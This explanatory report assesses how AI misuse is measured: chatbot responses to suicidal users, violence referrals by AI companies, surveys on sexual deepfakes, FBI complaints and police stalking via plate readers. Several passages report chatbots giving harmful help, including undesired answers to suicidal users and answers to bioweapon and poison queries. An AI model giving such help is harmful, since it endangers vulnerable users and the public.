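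The 0.15% doesn't affect the fall in harm per conversation. Within each year it multiplies both the conversations at risk and the undesired responses, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. The fall depends almost entirely on the drop in error rates from 60% to 20% and then 8%, which is the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so the true rates were probably much lower. If each was a tenth of what Mengesha and colleagues assumed, there would have been about 240,000 undesired responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but the rate per conversation would still have fallen to 57% of its 2024 level.

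The size of the fall is also uncertain. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but when clinicians compared the model behind the 60% figure with its successor on difficult conversations about suicide, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers. OpenAI separately estimates that its October update reduced undesired answers in real use by 65% compared with the August version. Using these two reductions instead, the harm per conversation in 2025 would be about 89% of the 2024 level, and the total would have grown 2.7 times. This is only a rough check because it combines a test with a measurement of real use, but it suggests a much smaller improvement.

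The rise in the total is better supported than the fall in the rate. If the number of conversations at risk tripled, the rate would have had to fall by at least two-thirds to keep the total from rising. Even Mengesha and colleagues' favourable figures give a fall of only 43%.

### Requests for help with violence

No company appears to have published an equivalent of OpenAI's 0.15% figure that covers people who ask a chatbot to help them plan violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles such requests. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained reviewers read each flagged one in context to decide whether it breaks the rules. OpenAI bans users who break the rules, investigates a smaller set of cases in depth and notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The document gives no numbers for any of these stages.

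On 30 October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that there was no baseline for comparison. Most of the referrals presumably concerned threats to other people, since OpenAI's policy in 2025 was not to refer self-harm cases automatically (CADE, *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*). The number doesn't show how many of the referred users were planning an attack, or how many others OpenAI banned without telling the police.

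That second group could be large. OpenAI banned one account without telling anyone, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had received hundreds of queries about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the users but did not notify the authorities, according to a Korean summary by 이 (2026), *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*. The public learned of these queries from a newspaper, and "hundreds" counts only the queries that came to light, without a denominator.

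Referrals could increase without more users planning violence. In a letter in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI says it has made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The new criteria would produce more referrals from the same conversations. Hiring more reviewers could also increase referrals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages they are supposed to read.

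A referral doesn't establish intent either. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two conversations that Anthropic reported to the police within six weeks. In the first, a man wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later told a newspaper he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him. Anthropic has not published its threshold for such reports.

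Both companies do regularly publish other counts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American child-abuse hotline for January to June 2026. It also lists 794 government requests for user data, 28 of them emergencies. Anthropic has a similar page. Counts of data requests reflect cases where investigators already suspect someone, so they miss users whose plans nobody has noticed.

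OpenAI has promised its first community safety report for early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). To estimate how common violent planning is, readers would need the number of users flagged, the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, an estimate of the cases missed and the number of active users over the same period. To follow the trend, they would also need OpenAI to keep the same definitions between reports. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements of suicidal conversations may not be comparable with past ones.

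## Surveys and complaints from victims and users

Someone who loses money to a voice-cloning scam can complain to the police or the FBI, but the number of complaints depends on how willing victims are to come forward. In a survey, researchers choose a sample of people and ask all of them whether this has happened to them. Because the sample includes people who say no, researchers can estimate the share of people affected, which they can't do from complaints alone.

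A victim can file a complaint without interesting a journalist or a database editor, but must still notice the harm, realise that AI played a part, keep some evidence and tell an authority. To answer a survey, the victim only has to remember what happened. Neither method identifies AI misuse if the victim never noticed the harm or never realised that AI was involved. Surveys of offenders can identify such cases, because a person who makes a deepfake knows that it exists and how they made it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and company data for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for anyone to report.

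### Victims of sexual deepfakes

Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. They asked whether anyone had ever used the internet or a phone to share "sexual images of you without your consent", and 6.4% said yes. Of those, 26% said yes to the follow-up question, "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?" Multiplying the two gives about 1.7% of all adolescents. The 26% is based on only about 120 victims, so its 95% interval runs from 17% to 35%.

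The follow-up covered more than deepfakes, because its explanation of AI also mentioned altered voices and chatbots such as ChatGPT. A boy blackmailed with a real photo and AI-written messages could have answered yes. But a girl whose face somebody had put on another body might not think of the result as an image "of you". The researchers also counted everyone who didn't know whether AI was involved as a no, so they expect their figures to be too low.

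The survey also asked about adults who had tried to talk about sex online or get sexual images. This had happened to 11.3% of respondents, but only 8.6% of those said AI was involved. AI may be less common in such approaches, but it is also harder to spot there. Cubitt and colleagues point out that victims generally know whether a photo of them was ever taken, but can't easily tell that an adult has used AI to sound younger.

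They conclude that AI-facilitated abuse disproportionately targeted boys. Among victims of image sharing, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls reported AI involvement. But girls were more likely to be victims, so the shares of all boys and girls surveyed were closer, at about 1.9% and 1.5%. That is roughly 18 boys and 13 girls, a difference that chance could easily explain. The evidence that boys were targeted more is better for approaches by adults, where about 1.5% of boys and 0.5% of girls reported AI involvement, though these numbers are also small.

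Surveys have their own version of the disclosure problem, because people choose whether to take part. The Australian researchers sent 39,196 invitations, and their sample was less than 5% of that number. They weighted the answers by age, sex and location, but that doesn't correct for victims being more or less interested in the subject than other people. If victims of image sharing were twice as likely as others to respond, the true rate would be 3.3% instead of the reported 6.4%.

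A 2021 Australian survey with the same questions found that 21.3% of respondents had experienced at least one of the two kinds of abuse, compared with 14.9% in 2026. Cubitt and colleagues say that the results align, given the differences in sampling. That seems generous, since the 95% interval for 2026 ends at 16.6%. Either the abuse became rarer or the two surveys reached different kinds of people. If they reached different people, that difference could hide a moderate rise caused by AI. Results for other forms of abuse vary even more. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found three earlier studies of people photographed or filmed without consent, with rates from 10.7% to 33.2%.

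Some surveys count viewers rather than victims. Common Sense Media's *Teens and Explicit Deepfakes in the Age of AI* covers 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, surveyed in autumn 2025. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reports that 44% had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI imagery. A quarter of those, or about 11% of all the teenagers, had seen such imagery of themselves or someone they knew. A school of 1,000 pupils with only one victim would also have a rate of 11% if 110 pupils saw a picture of that classmate.

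Few young victims go to an authority. About two-thirds of the Australian victims had told somebody. Of those, 13.2% (roughly 9% of all victims) had told an authority, a category that includes teachers, doctors, helplines and the police, while 18.7% had told a chatbot. An AI company may therefore hold a record of abuse that the police never hear about. These figures cover all the abuse in the survey, most of which did not involve AI as far as the victims knew.

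### What the FBI's complaints count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of almost $20.9 billion. It labels 22,364 of them (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. A complaint gets the label if it contains "a reference to artificial intelligence". This presumably includes complaints from investors who mention that a fake trading robot was advertised as AI, even if the swindler used none, but it would exclude those from victims who didn't realise that a voice was cloned.

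How often complaints mention AI depends heavily on the crime.

| Crime type | All complaints in 2025 | AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment or stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

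Two of the crimes that rely most on written messages have the lowest shares of complaints that mention AI. In April 2025 the detectors built by the Columbia and Chicago researchers classified 14% of business email compromise messages as AI-written, about 25 times the share of complaints about that crime that mention AI. The comparison is rough, because the detectors examined emails collected by a security company, while the complaints come from people who noticed a fraud. But one would expect a large gap if victims seldom recognise AI-written text.

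The FBI makes a similar argument about investment fraud. Complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, and the FBI takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the figures don't demonstrate it, because the gap would be just as large if most investment swindlers didn't use AI.

Most fraud victims never complain to an authority. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases, usually to the seller or manufacturer. They complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints, in only 4.8% of cases, and to a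 state or federal authority in less than 1%.

The FBI's count is hard to scale up with these rates because the rate varies with the type of fraud. Anderson found that around 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to an agency or a Bureau, compared with less than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. If 1% of victims complained, the FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints would represent about 2.2 million victims, but at 20% they would represent about 112,000. The average loss in these complaints is almost $40,000, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than people who bought a weight-loss product. Neither estimate includes victims who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

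Anderson's complaint rates barely changed across the three surveys, which is some reason to trust trends in complaints more than totals. But changes to the complaint form can shift those trends. Grosz and Raval (2024), economists at the FTC, found that complaints to the agency rose 28% when it made its online form easier to complete. The additional complaints were more likely than the rest to concern telemarketing and impostor scams.

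The FBI's 2025 report doesn't support Raza's claim, attributed to FBI reports, that complaints about synthetic media have grown more than tenfold. Its three-year tables for people over 60 list 3,143 AI-related complaints for 2025, with a note that the FBI did not record that label in 2023 or 2024. Raza's claim that statistics on business email compromise include some voice-clone fraud may be better supported, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type and business email compromise can involve cloned voices.

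Even a complete count of losses would leave out failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake scams. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using the general population as the exposed group, because nobody knows how many people scammers called, and they call this a weak denominator.

### Asking people about their own misconduct

Researchers can also ask people whether they have misused AI themselves. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, describes how Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults online in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how many times, since turning 18, respondents had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. They also asked about making such images and threatening to share them.

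Overall, 3.2% admitted at least one of these acts involving AI. The rates were 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The researchers probably weighted the countries by population, which would give about 3.2%, because the simple average is 4.1%. The overall figure counts acts since a person turned 18, so it doesn't show how many people commit them in a year.

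Surveys that ask people about their own misuse can reveal private cases that victim surveys miss. If a man makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself, only he can report it. These surveys can also include people who never appear in court. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* describes interviews with perpetrators, none of whom had faced legal consequences.

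People may well deny such conduct even in an anonymous survey, which would make 3.2% too low. Careless or joking answers raise the figure. If 1% of the sample ticked yes without having done it, almost a third of the admissions would be false. Participants also reported sharing images of men more often than of women (56% and 41%), whereas the victims in the Almendralejo case were girls. Perhaps fakes of men are more common than the press suggests, or perhaps people find it easier to admit to a joke about a male friend than to the abuse of a woman.

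Some surveys combine answers that should be counted separately. NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) reports that almost one in six of 1,700 people surveyed in the United Kingdom had made a deepfake or would do so in future. That figure includes humorous deepfakes. Fowler reports that nearly one in five American teenagers had made sexual AI imagery or knew someone who had, so several teenagers may have been referring to the same classmate.

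A list experiment lets people report their own misconduct without anyone learning who committed it. Researchers randomly divide the sample into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI to compile a file on a former partner". People report only how many statements apply to them, so an answer of "two" doesn't reveal whether the sensitive statement is one of them.

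Since chance decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should apply about equally often in both. Any further difference between the average answers comes from the sensitive statement:

*rate of misconduct = average with five statements − average with four statements*

If the averages are 2.0 and 1.9, the difference is 0.1, so an estimated 10% of people have compiled such a file.

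The method doesn't protect someone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one does. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that seldom all apply to the same person. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the sensitive statement doesn't change how they answer the others.

The larger drawback is lower precision, because the harmless statements add random variation. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 1 and each group contains 1,000 people. The 95% margin is then about 9 percentage points, so the true share behind the 10% estimate could be anything from 1% to 19%. Dividing Umbach's 7,231 participants into two groups would still leave a margin of nearly 5 points, which is more than the 3.2% who admitted to sexual deepfakes. A direct question to the same sample has a margin of about 0.4 points. To get within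 one point with a list experiment, researchers would need about 77,000 people in each group. The method therefore suits fairly common misconduct, such as secretly looking up a partner, much better than rare misconduct, such as attack planning.

### Surveys of private use

People have less reason to hide that they ask a chatbot for advice. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey by Ueda and colleagues in which 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 used AI at least weekly for mental health support. They also cite a survey by Robb and Mann from April and May 2025, in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, which are designed for conversations that feel personal. Only 12% used them specifically for emotional support, so the apparent size of the group at risk depends greatly on which use we count.

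At least once a week, 36.6% of adolescents in the Australian survey asked AI for personal advice, 22.2% asked it for counselling and about 12% told it about hurtful experiences. Cubitt and colleagues also give a figure of 17%, which is the share whose average answer across the three questions was at least weekly. They describe it as the share who did all three weekly, but that share can't be higher than about 12%.

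All these figures measure exposure, not harm. Among a million adults, a rate of 35% means 350,000 weekly users. If AI's answers seriously harm one user in 100, 3,500 people are harmed; if they harm one in 10,000, 35 are. The survey result would be the same in either case, even if most users benefited from asking. Company statistics on suicidal conversations have the same limitation.

Researchers could survey users about whether a chatbot's advice had hurt them, but they would miss the worst outcomes, because people who have killed themselves can't answer. Someone who has slowly become dependent on a chatbot may report that it helps.

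### What respondents don't know

Victim surveys can't measure covert surveillance, because people can't report dossiers they don't know about. A dissident may suspect that the state is watching her, perhaps because an officer has mentioned something she wrote privately, but she still can't tell whether an analyst or a language model found the message.

Surveys of offenders avoid this problem for jealous partners and nosy employers, who are numerous enough to turn up in a sample, but not for intelligence officers, who are too rare. If one adult in 100,000 works in an office that compiles such dossiers, a random sample of 7,231 adults has only a 7% chance of including even one, and that person would have good reason to lie.

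## Court files, audit logs and leaks

When a police officer uses a camera system to secretly track a woman's car, the system may log every search he makes. Seized phones, court exhibits and unprotected servers can contain similar evidence of private misuse. Outsiders usually see this evidence only after a prosecutor brings charges, an agency audits its own staff, someone files a public-records request, or a company fails to secure its data.

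### The Costa Mesa case

In April 2026 a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours: unauthorised computer access and fraud, annoying and repeated phone calls, and contempt of court. According to prosecutors, as reported by New Santa Ana (2026), he ran 13 searches unrelated to his job in a state police database between June and December 2023. The people he looked up included a woman with whom he was having an affair, someone she had dated, and his wife. He also used the department's licence-plate readers to find the cars of the woman and her romantic interests so he could follow them. He received three years of informal probation and had to complete a 52-week domestic violence programme.

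The department had put him on leave in December 2023, but in June 2024 he could still get into the plate-reader system, and he used it to find the address of the woman's new boyfriend. Voice of OC's *Will Costa Mesa ditch license plate surveillance cameras after cop stalking scandal* (2026) reports that he no longer had his job by then. Lin's *Ex-Calif. officer pleads guilty to tracking woman using LE database* and New Santa Ana both report that he was still on leave and did not receive notice of dismissal until 28 June. He should not have had access whether he was on leave or no longer employed.

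The plate readers are roadside cameras from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, and use image recognition to read the plates of passing cars. Only the plate-reader searches are AI misuse, because the 13 queries went to a conventional police database. The published accounts don't give the number of plate-reader searches, so the extent of AI misuse in a case can remain unknown even after a guilty plea.

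This officer was also unusually easy to catch. Over nine months he called and messaged the woman thousands of times, sometimes more than 100 times in a day. If he had looked up her car every evening and never contacted her, she would have had much less reason to go to the police.

The AI Incident Database added the case as Incident 1697 in September 2026, five months after the plea and about three years after the misconduct began. That month it also added the case of a police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, who was arrested in 2022 for tracking his estranged wife with Flock.

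Some officers never appear in a court file because their conduct wasn't clearly a crime where they worked. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) describes an Idaho sheriff who searched for his wife's car several times a day. The state's attorney general did not prosecute him, partly because Idaho has no separate offence of misusing a plate reader. At least eight states have one. A count of prosecutions would make those states look worse than Idaho even if their officers behaved the same way.

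### How search logs became public

Flock has more than 120,000 cameras and about 140,000 active users, according to The Washington Post. An officer needs no warrant to look up a plate, but the system logs the search and prompts the officer for a reason. Police agencies hold these logs, and some have released them in response to public-records requests. Because most agencies share their cameras with others, one town's log also lists searches by officers from elsewhere. A town that releases its log can expose an officer whose own department would have refused the request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that outside and local officers together often search a single city's system hundreds of thousands of times a month (EFF 2026).

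A website called Have I Been Flocked collects the released logs and lets drivers look up their own plates. Marci Bakely, who lives in Georgia, used it to find out how her former boyfriend, the police chief of a nearby town, kept learning where she had been. She had searched her home for hidden cameras and taken her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker. He eventually texted her that he had used a Flock camera, but presented it as a single lapse. The logs contained roughly 600 searches for her plates and her teenage daughter's.

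The chief whom Bakely accused of stalking her ran the department that held the evidence. In August 2025 a judge refused her a restraining order because she had no evidence to support her current allegations. State investigators arrested the chief three months later, but he died before trial, so the public log is now a fuller record of what he did than any judgment will be.

In Milwaukee, too, a victim found the searches on the website before the officer's department did. IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* reports that the officer searched for a woman he was dating and her former partner 179 times in two months. The OECD's monitor listed the case when prosecutors charged him, under the title *Milwaukee Police Officer Misuses AI License Plate System for Personal Surveillance* (2026). He pleaded guilty and received a year's probation and a $500 fine,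 according to FOX6's *Flock search misuse*.

Audit logs may become a less useful source of known cases. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* reports that Flock gave this advice after released records exposed customers' searches, and that the company plans to let customers redact logs. The site campaigns against Flock, so its account is partisan. But if agencies release less, fewer victims will find themselves in the logs, and the number of known cases could fall even if officers misuse the system as often as before.

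Researchers have also used logs to study other police software. *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police* (2020) audited a social media monitoring tool, with help from a legal group that pursued the records requests. It showed that such an audit is possible, but the logs were incomplete, and police forces, software companies and platforms did not make their data accessible. Social media monitoring is closer than plate-reading to the dossiers that AI companies have found in accounts on their own services, so more audits of it would be useful.

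### What officers give as their reason

Officers who misuse the system can enter a legitimate-sounding reason for a search, so reading the reasons in a log may not reveal improper searches. The Milwaukee officer typed "investigation" all 179 times. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, admitted searching for a woman's car and labelling the searches "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint.

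Vague reasons are also too common to single anyone out. DeFlock Joplin, an advocacy group in Missouri, obtained its city's logs and found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% were linked to a criminal case. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) covers an EFF analysis that found officers had entered "LMAO", "idk" or random characters. An officer with a real case might do that out of laziness, so these entries are better evidence of poor supervision than of stalking. In late 2025 Flock began steering officers towards a menu of set reasons, and many now choose "other". Joke entries may therefore become rarer even if the searches themselves don't improve.

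Occasionally the reason given for a search is itself evidence of misuse. Techdirt describes hundreds of searches by more than 80 agencies between June 2024 and October 2025 that used terms for Romani people, some of them slurs, often without naming a suspected crime.

The logged reason can also make a legitimate search look improper. EFF found a search in Davidson, North Carolina, labelled "Employment Background". The police chief told EFF that the investigator had worded the entry poorly, and that a background check had turned up a possible breach of a protective order. That explanation was not in the log, and readers have only the chief's word for it.

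Officers describe some searches accurately and defend them. The police force of Buford City Schools in Georgia ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. EFF considers this an abuse of a crime-fighting tool, while the school system says it is protecting itself against residency fraud. These checks made up more than half of the agency's searches. Its rate of improper use is therefore above 50% if EFF is right and possibly close to zero if the school system is, and nothing else in the log could settle the dispute.

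### A rate from Atlanta

Unlike a prosecution, a complete log gives the total number of searches, so auditors can calculate what share were questionable. In 2026, the mayor of Atlanta ordered an audit of the city police department's Flock searches. Auditors flagged 79 of 115,578 searches, or 0.07%, for further review (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*).

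The city stressed that a flagged search is not necessarily a violation. In September the police chief expected the investigation to take up to 60 days. In mid-November 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reported that the investigation would finish within the next 60 days and that the other 99.93% of searches had complied with policy. That compliance claim is stronger than the first audit result, because an unflagged search may be proper or may have been logged with a plausible reason but no actual case.

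Auditors could test this by checking a random sample of the unflagged searches against case files. If they checked 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged searches were improper. That would still allow for about 115 improper searches, more than the 79 they flagged, so narrowing the estimate further would require a much larger sample.

A share of searches is also an odd measure of stalking, because a few obsessive officers can account for much of it. The Georgia chief's 600 or so searches would make up 0.5% of a log the size of Atlanta's. Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) lists an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly searched for his former girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times, which would be nearly 9% of the same log. The number of officers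 who ran at least one improper search and the number of people they tracked would be more informative.

Even counts of officers can be unreliable. One officer in Indianapolis allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so the log would have attributed the searches to the colleague. Auditors may also have misuse of their own to hide. Prosecutors in Milwaukee have charged an internal-affairs detective with misconduct in public office and misusing a GPS device. He had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock, and investigators found that he too had used it to watch someone.

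### More audits, more cases

The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, 46 of them in cases involving Flock. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a partner, a former partner, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the number "infinitesimally small" compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country. The 46 officers are about one in 3,000 of Flock's 140,000 users, but that count leaves out anyone who wasn't caught. Mengesha and colleagues treat the entries in an incident database as a lower bound on harm. A tally of accusations should be read the same way, though some accusations may be false.

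The people closest to the problem disagree about its size. Police in Niceville, Florida, fired an officer for 192 improper searches. He told The Washington Post that pretty much everybody in the department misused the system, but his former chief replied that an audit had found only one person out of compliance. Both had an interest in how widespread the misuse appeared.

The Institute for Justice, a civil-liberties law firm, notes that only a few of the cases on its list first came to light through internal investigations. Most surfaced because a victim reported an officer, usually as part of a wider complaint of stalking. The list therefore over-represents officers who also threatened or confronted their victims. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) introduced the firm's larger catalogue in August. That catalogue lists more than 100 incidents, but it also includes wrongful stops,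 many of which will be errors rather than misuse.

Audits may be starting to supply a larger share of the evidence. In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional feature that scans for suspicious patterns, such as repeated queries about one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. About a quarter of agencies had switched it on by August, and the police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after it flagged signs of misconduct. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes a wave of allegations in Georgia. Flock then made audits compulsory (Minor, Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety mandates new audits for license-plate camera searches*).

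The firm's list of romantic stalking cases grew at about the same time. It dates 15 cases to the first six months of 2026 (2.5 a month) and 34 to the next three (more than 11 a month). Many of the searches were old, so the increase surely does not mean that officers became four times as likely to stalk people that summer. A deputy in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, for example, had been looking up his former fiancée for several years before his department fired him in August. At least three of the July and August cases came from internal audits. Five cases on the list, including the one in Jefferson Parish, came to light after reporters noticed odd patterns in released logs or questioned a department.

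The list's dates are rough. It puts one case in December 2025, although the alleged searches continued until the following August. Imprecise dates are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise, which mostly reflects cases that were already in the logs but that nobody had read. The rise also suggests that other private misuse that is well logged but not audited could be just as badly undercounted. Plate readers may be a special case, though, because so many people have access to them and many of those people know someone they would like to track.

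All these cases are American. The United States has public-records laws, local newspapers that use them, and prosecutors who publish press releases about police officers. The Iranian and Malian security services face none of these, so the American total is not evidence that American police are the worst offenders.

### Facial recognition that case files leave out

Police may also use AI in an investigation and not mention it afterwards. For a 2024 investigation of facial recognition, The Washington Post obtained records from police in 15 states covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations. Officers often obscured their use of the software in their reports, for instance by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". Defendants frequently did not learn that the software had suggested them as suspects.

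Most of those searches were probably lawful, and we can't tell from the records what share were improper. The records do show that searching court files for "facial recognition" would miss many uses of it, both proper and improper. The reporters found them because they asked for records of the software's use instead of starting from the prosecutions. Their sample still depended on which departments were willing to answer.

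### Chatbot conversations found after an attack

Investigators often find records of private chatbot advice because they are looking into a violent act. On 1 October 2024 a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. His indictment for attempted murder disclosed that he had planned the attack in detail and used ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database added the case as Incident 1691 in September 2026, almost two years after the attack.

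If the attacker dies, there is no trial, so the police or the AI company must decide whether to disclose the conversations. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. Its staff had considered telling the Canadian police but concluded that the case did not meet the company's threshold for a referral. The public learned about the ban and the decision not to tell the police only after the shooting.

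For about eight months, OpenAI held a record that no outsider could have counted. The ban shows that the conversations broke OpenAI's rules, but not whether ChatGPT gave the attacker useful help or whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings.

Cases like these will become more common in court files whether or not chatbots make violence more likely. More than a billion people now use AI, so detectives who search a suspect's phone will more often find chatbot conversations, much as they find web searches. To learn whether the advice matters, researchers would have to compare attackers with people who had similar conversations but did not attack anyone, and only the AI companies have records of those people.

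### Exposed databases

A leak can expose misuse even when nobody is arrested and no victim speaks up. The leaked Colombian military files described earlier showed what a surveillance product could do, but some leaks show what ordinary users did. In 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database belonging to GenNomis, a South Korean image generator. It held about 95,000 records, including users' prompts and the resulting pictures. Some were sexual images that appeared to show children, and others showed celebrities altered to look like children. Fowler described examples but did not sort the whole collection, so the 95,000 figure is a count of all records, not of abuse images.

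In the same year, the security company UpGuard looked for servers running open-weight models that their operators had accidentally left open to the internet. Over 24 hours it collected nearly 1,000 prompts, many of them from sexual role-play. It identified 108 characters or storylines, five of which involved children. A written fantasy is not necessarily misuse, since it may harm nobody else. But the prompts offer a rare look at how people use models whose developers have no logs to search.

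Five out of 108 is 4.6%, but with so few cases, the margin of error from chance alone runs from about 2% to 10%. The larger problem is that the servers were not a random sample. They belonged to people who ran role-play services and configured them badly. The sample would have missed someone who generates abuse imagery on a home computer with no open connection, or an intelligence office whose technicians secured its servers.

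Within a single service, though, a leak can be more representative than a court file. GenNomis users did nothing to attract attention, and the company did not choose which of their pictures to expose. A researcher who could lawfully classify a random sample of such a database would get a fair estimate of what that service had stored. The estimate would apply only to that service and would leave out anything already deleted.

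## Estimating what the sources miss

An audit or a leak can show what happened in one police department or on one company's server, but estimating a total requires an assumption about unrecorded cases. That assumption often affects the estimate more than the data do. Statistical methods can make the assumption explicit, but all of them work better for events such as shipwrecks and car crashes than for misuses such as compiling secret dossiers.

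### Bounds

Suppose a source records 10% of all misuse, and 2% of its entries concern surveillance. The recorded surveillance cases then make up 0.2% of all misuse. Nobody knows what the unrecorded 90% consists of. If none of it is surveillance, the true share is 0.2%. If all of it is, the true share is 90.2%. In general:

*lowest possible share = coverage × recorded share*

*highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − coverage)*

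The bounds assume only that the source covers 10% of misuse, and that figure has to come from somewhere else. A source with a million entries has the same bounds as one with a thousand if both cover 10%. Doubling the coverage to 20% would only narrow the range to between 0.4% and 80.4%.

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for data with missing cases. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists these bounds among the methods researchers could apply to incident databases, although the paper is about how much automation adds to the harm from AI failures.

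To get a narrower range, an analyst has to assume more. One option is to assume a limit on how much less likely surveillance is to be recorded than other misuse. If the two are equally likely to be recorded, the true share is the recorded 2%. If surveillance is 50 times less likely to be recorded, the true share is about 51%, because each recorded surveillance case represents 50 times as many real cases as a recorded case of other misuse. With the 216-fold gap from the earlier invented example, it would be about 82%. This method doesn't require knowing the coverage, and a reader who finds a 50-fold gap implausible can recalculate with another number.

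### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents.

Suppose one list contains 60 events, another contains 40, and 12 events are on both. The first list therefore has 12 of the 40 events on the second, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all events, its 60 entries imply a total of 200:

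*estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200*

Together the lists contain 88 different events (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 are on neither. Because the lists share so few events, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 265 for the total number of events.

The formula assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on the second. This assumption fails when editors copy events from each other's lists. Suppose the editors of the second list read the first and add 20 events they had missed. Their list grows to 60 and the overlap to 32, so the estimated total drops to about 113 (60 × 60 ÷ 32). The two lists together still contain 88 different events, but the estimate of how many events both have missed falls from 112 to about 25.

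Two incident lists can share the same gaps even if their editors don't copy from each other. If both lists depend on the same newspapers, a deepfake of a film star will probably be on both and a dossier compiled with AI on neither. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, so comparing the two to estimate what both miss would make the record look more complete than it is.

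Failed matches have the opposite effect. AI companies often withhold the names of users and victims, so an analyst may not realise that a company's case and a newspaper's story describe the same event. If the analyst recognises only 8 of the 12 shared events, the estimate rises from 200 to 300.

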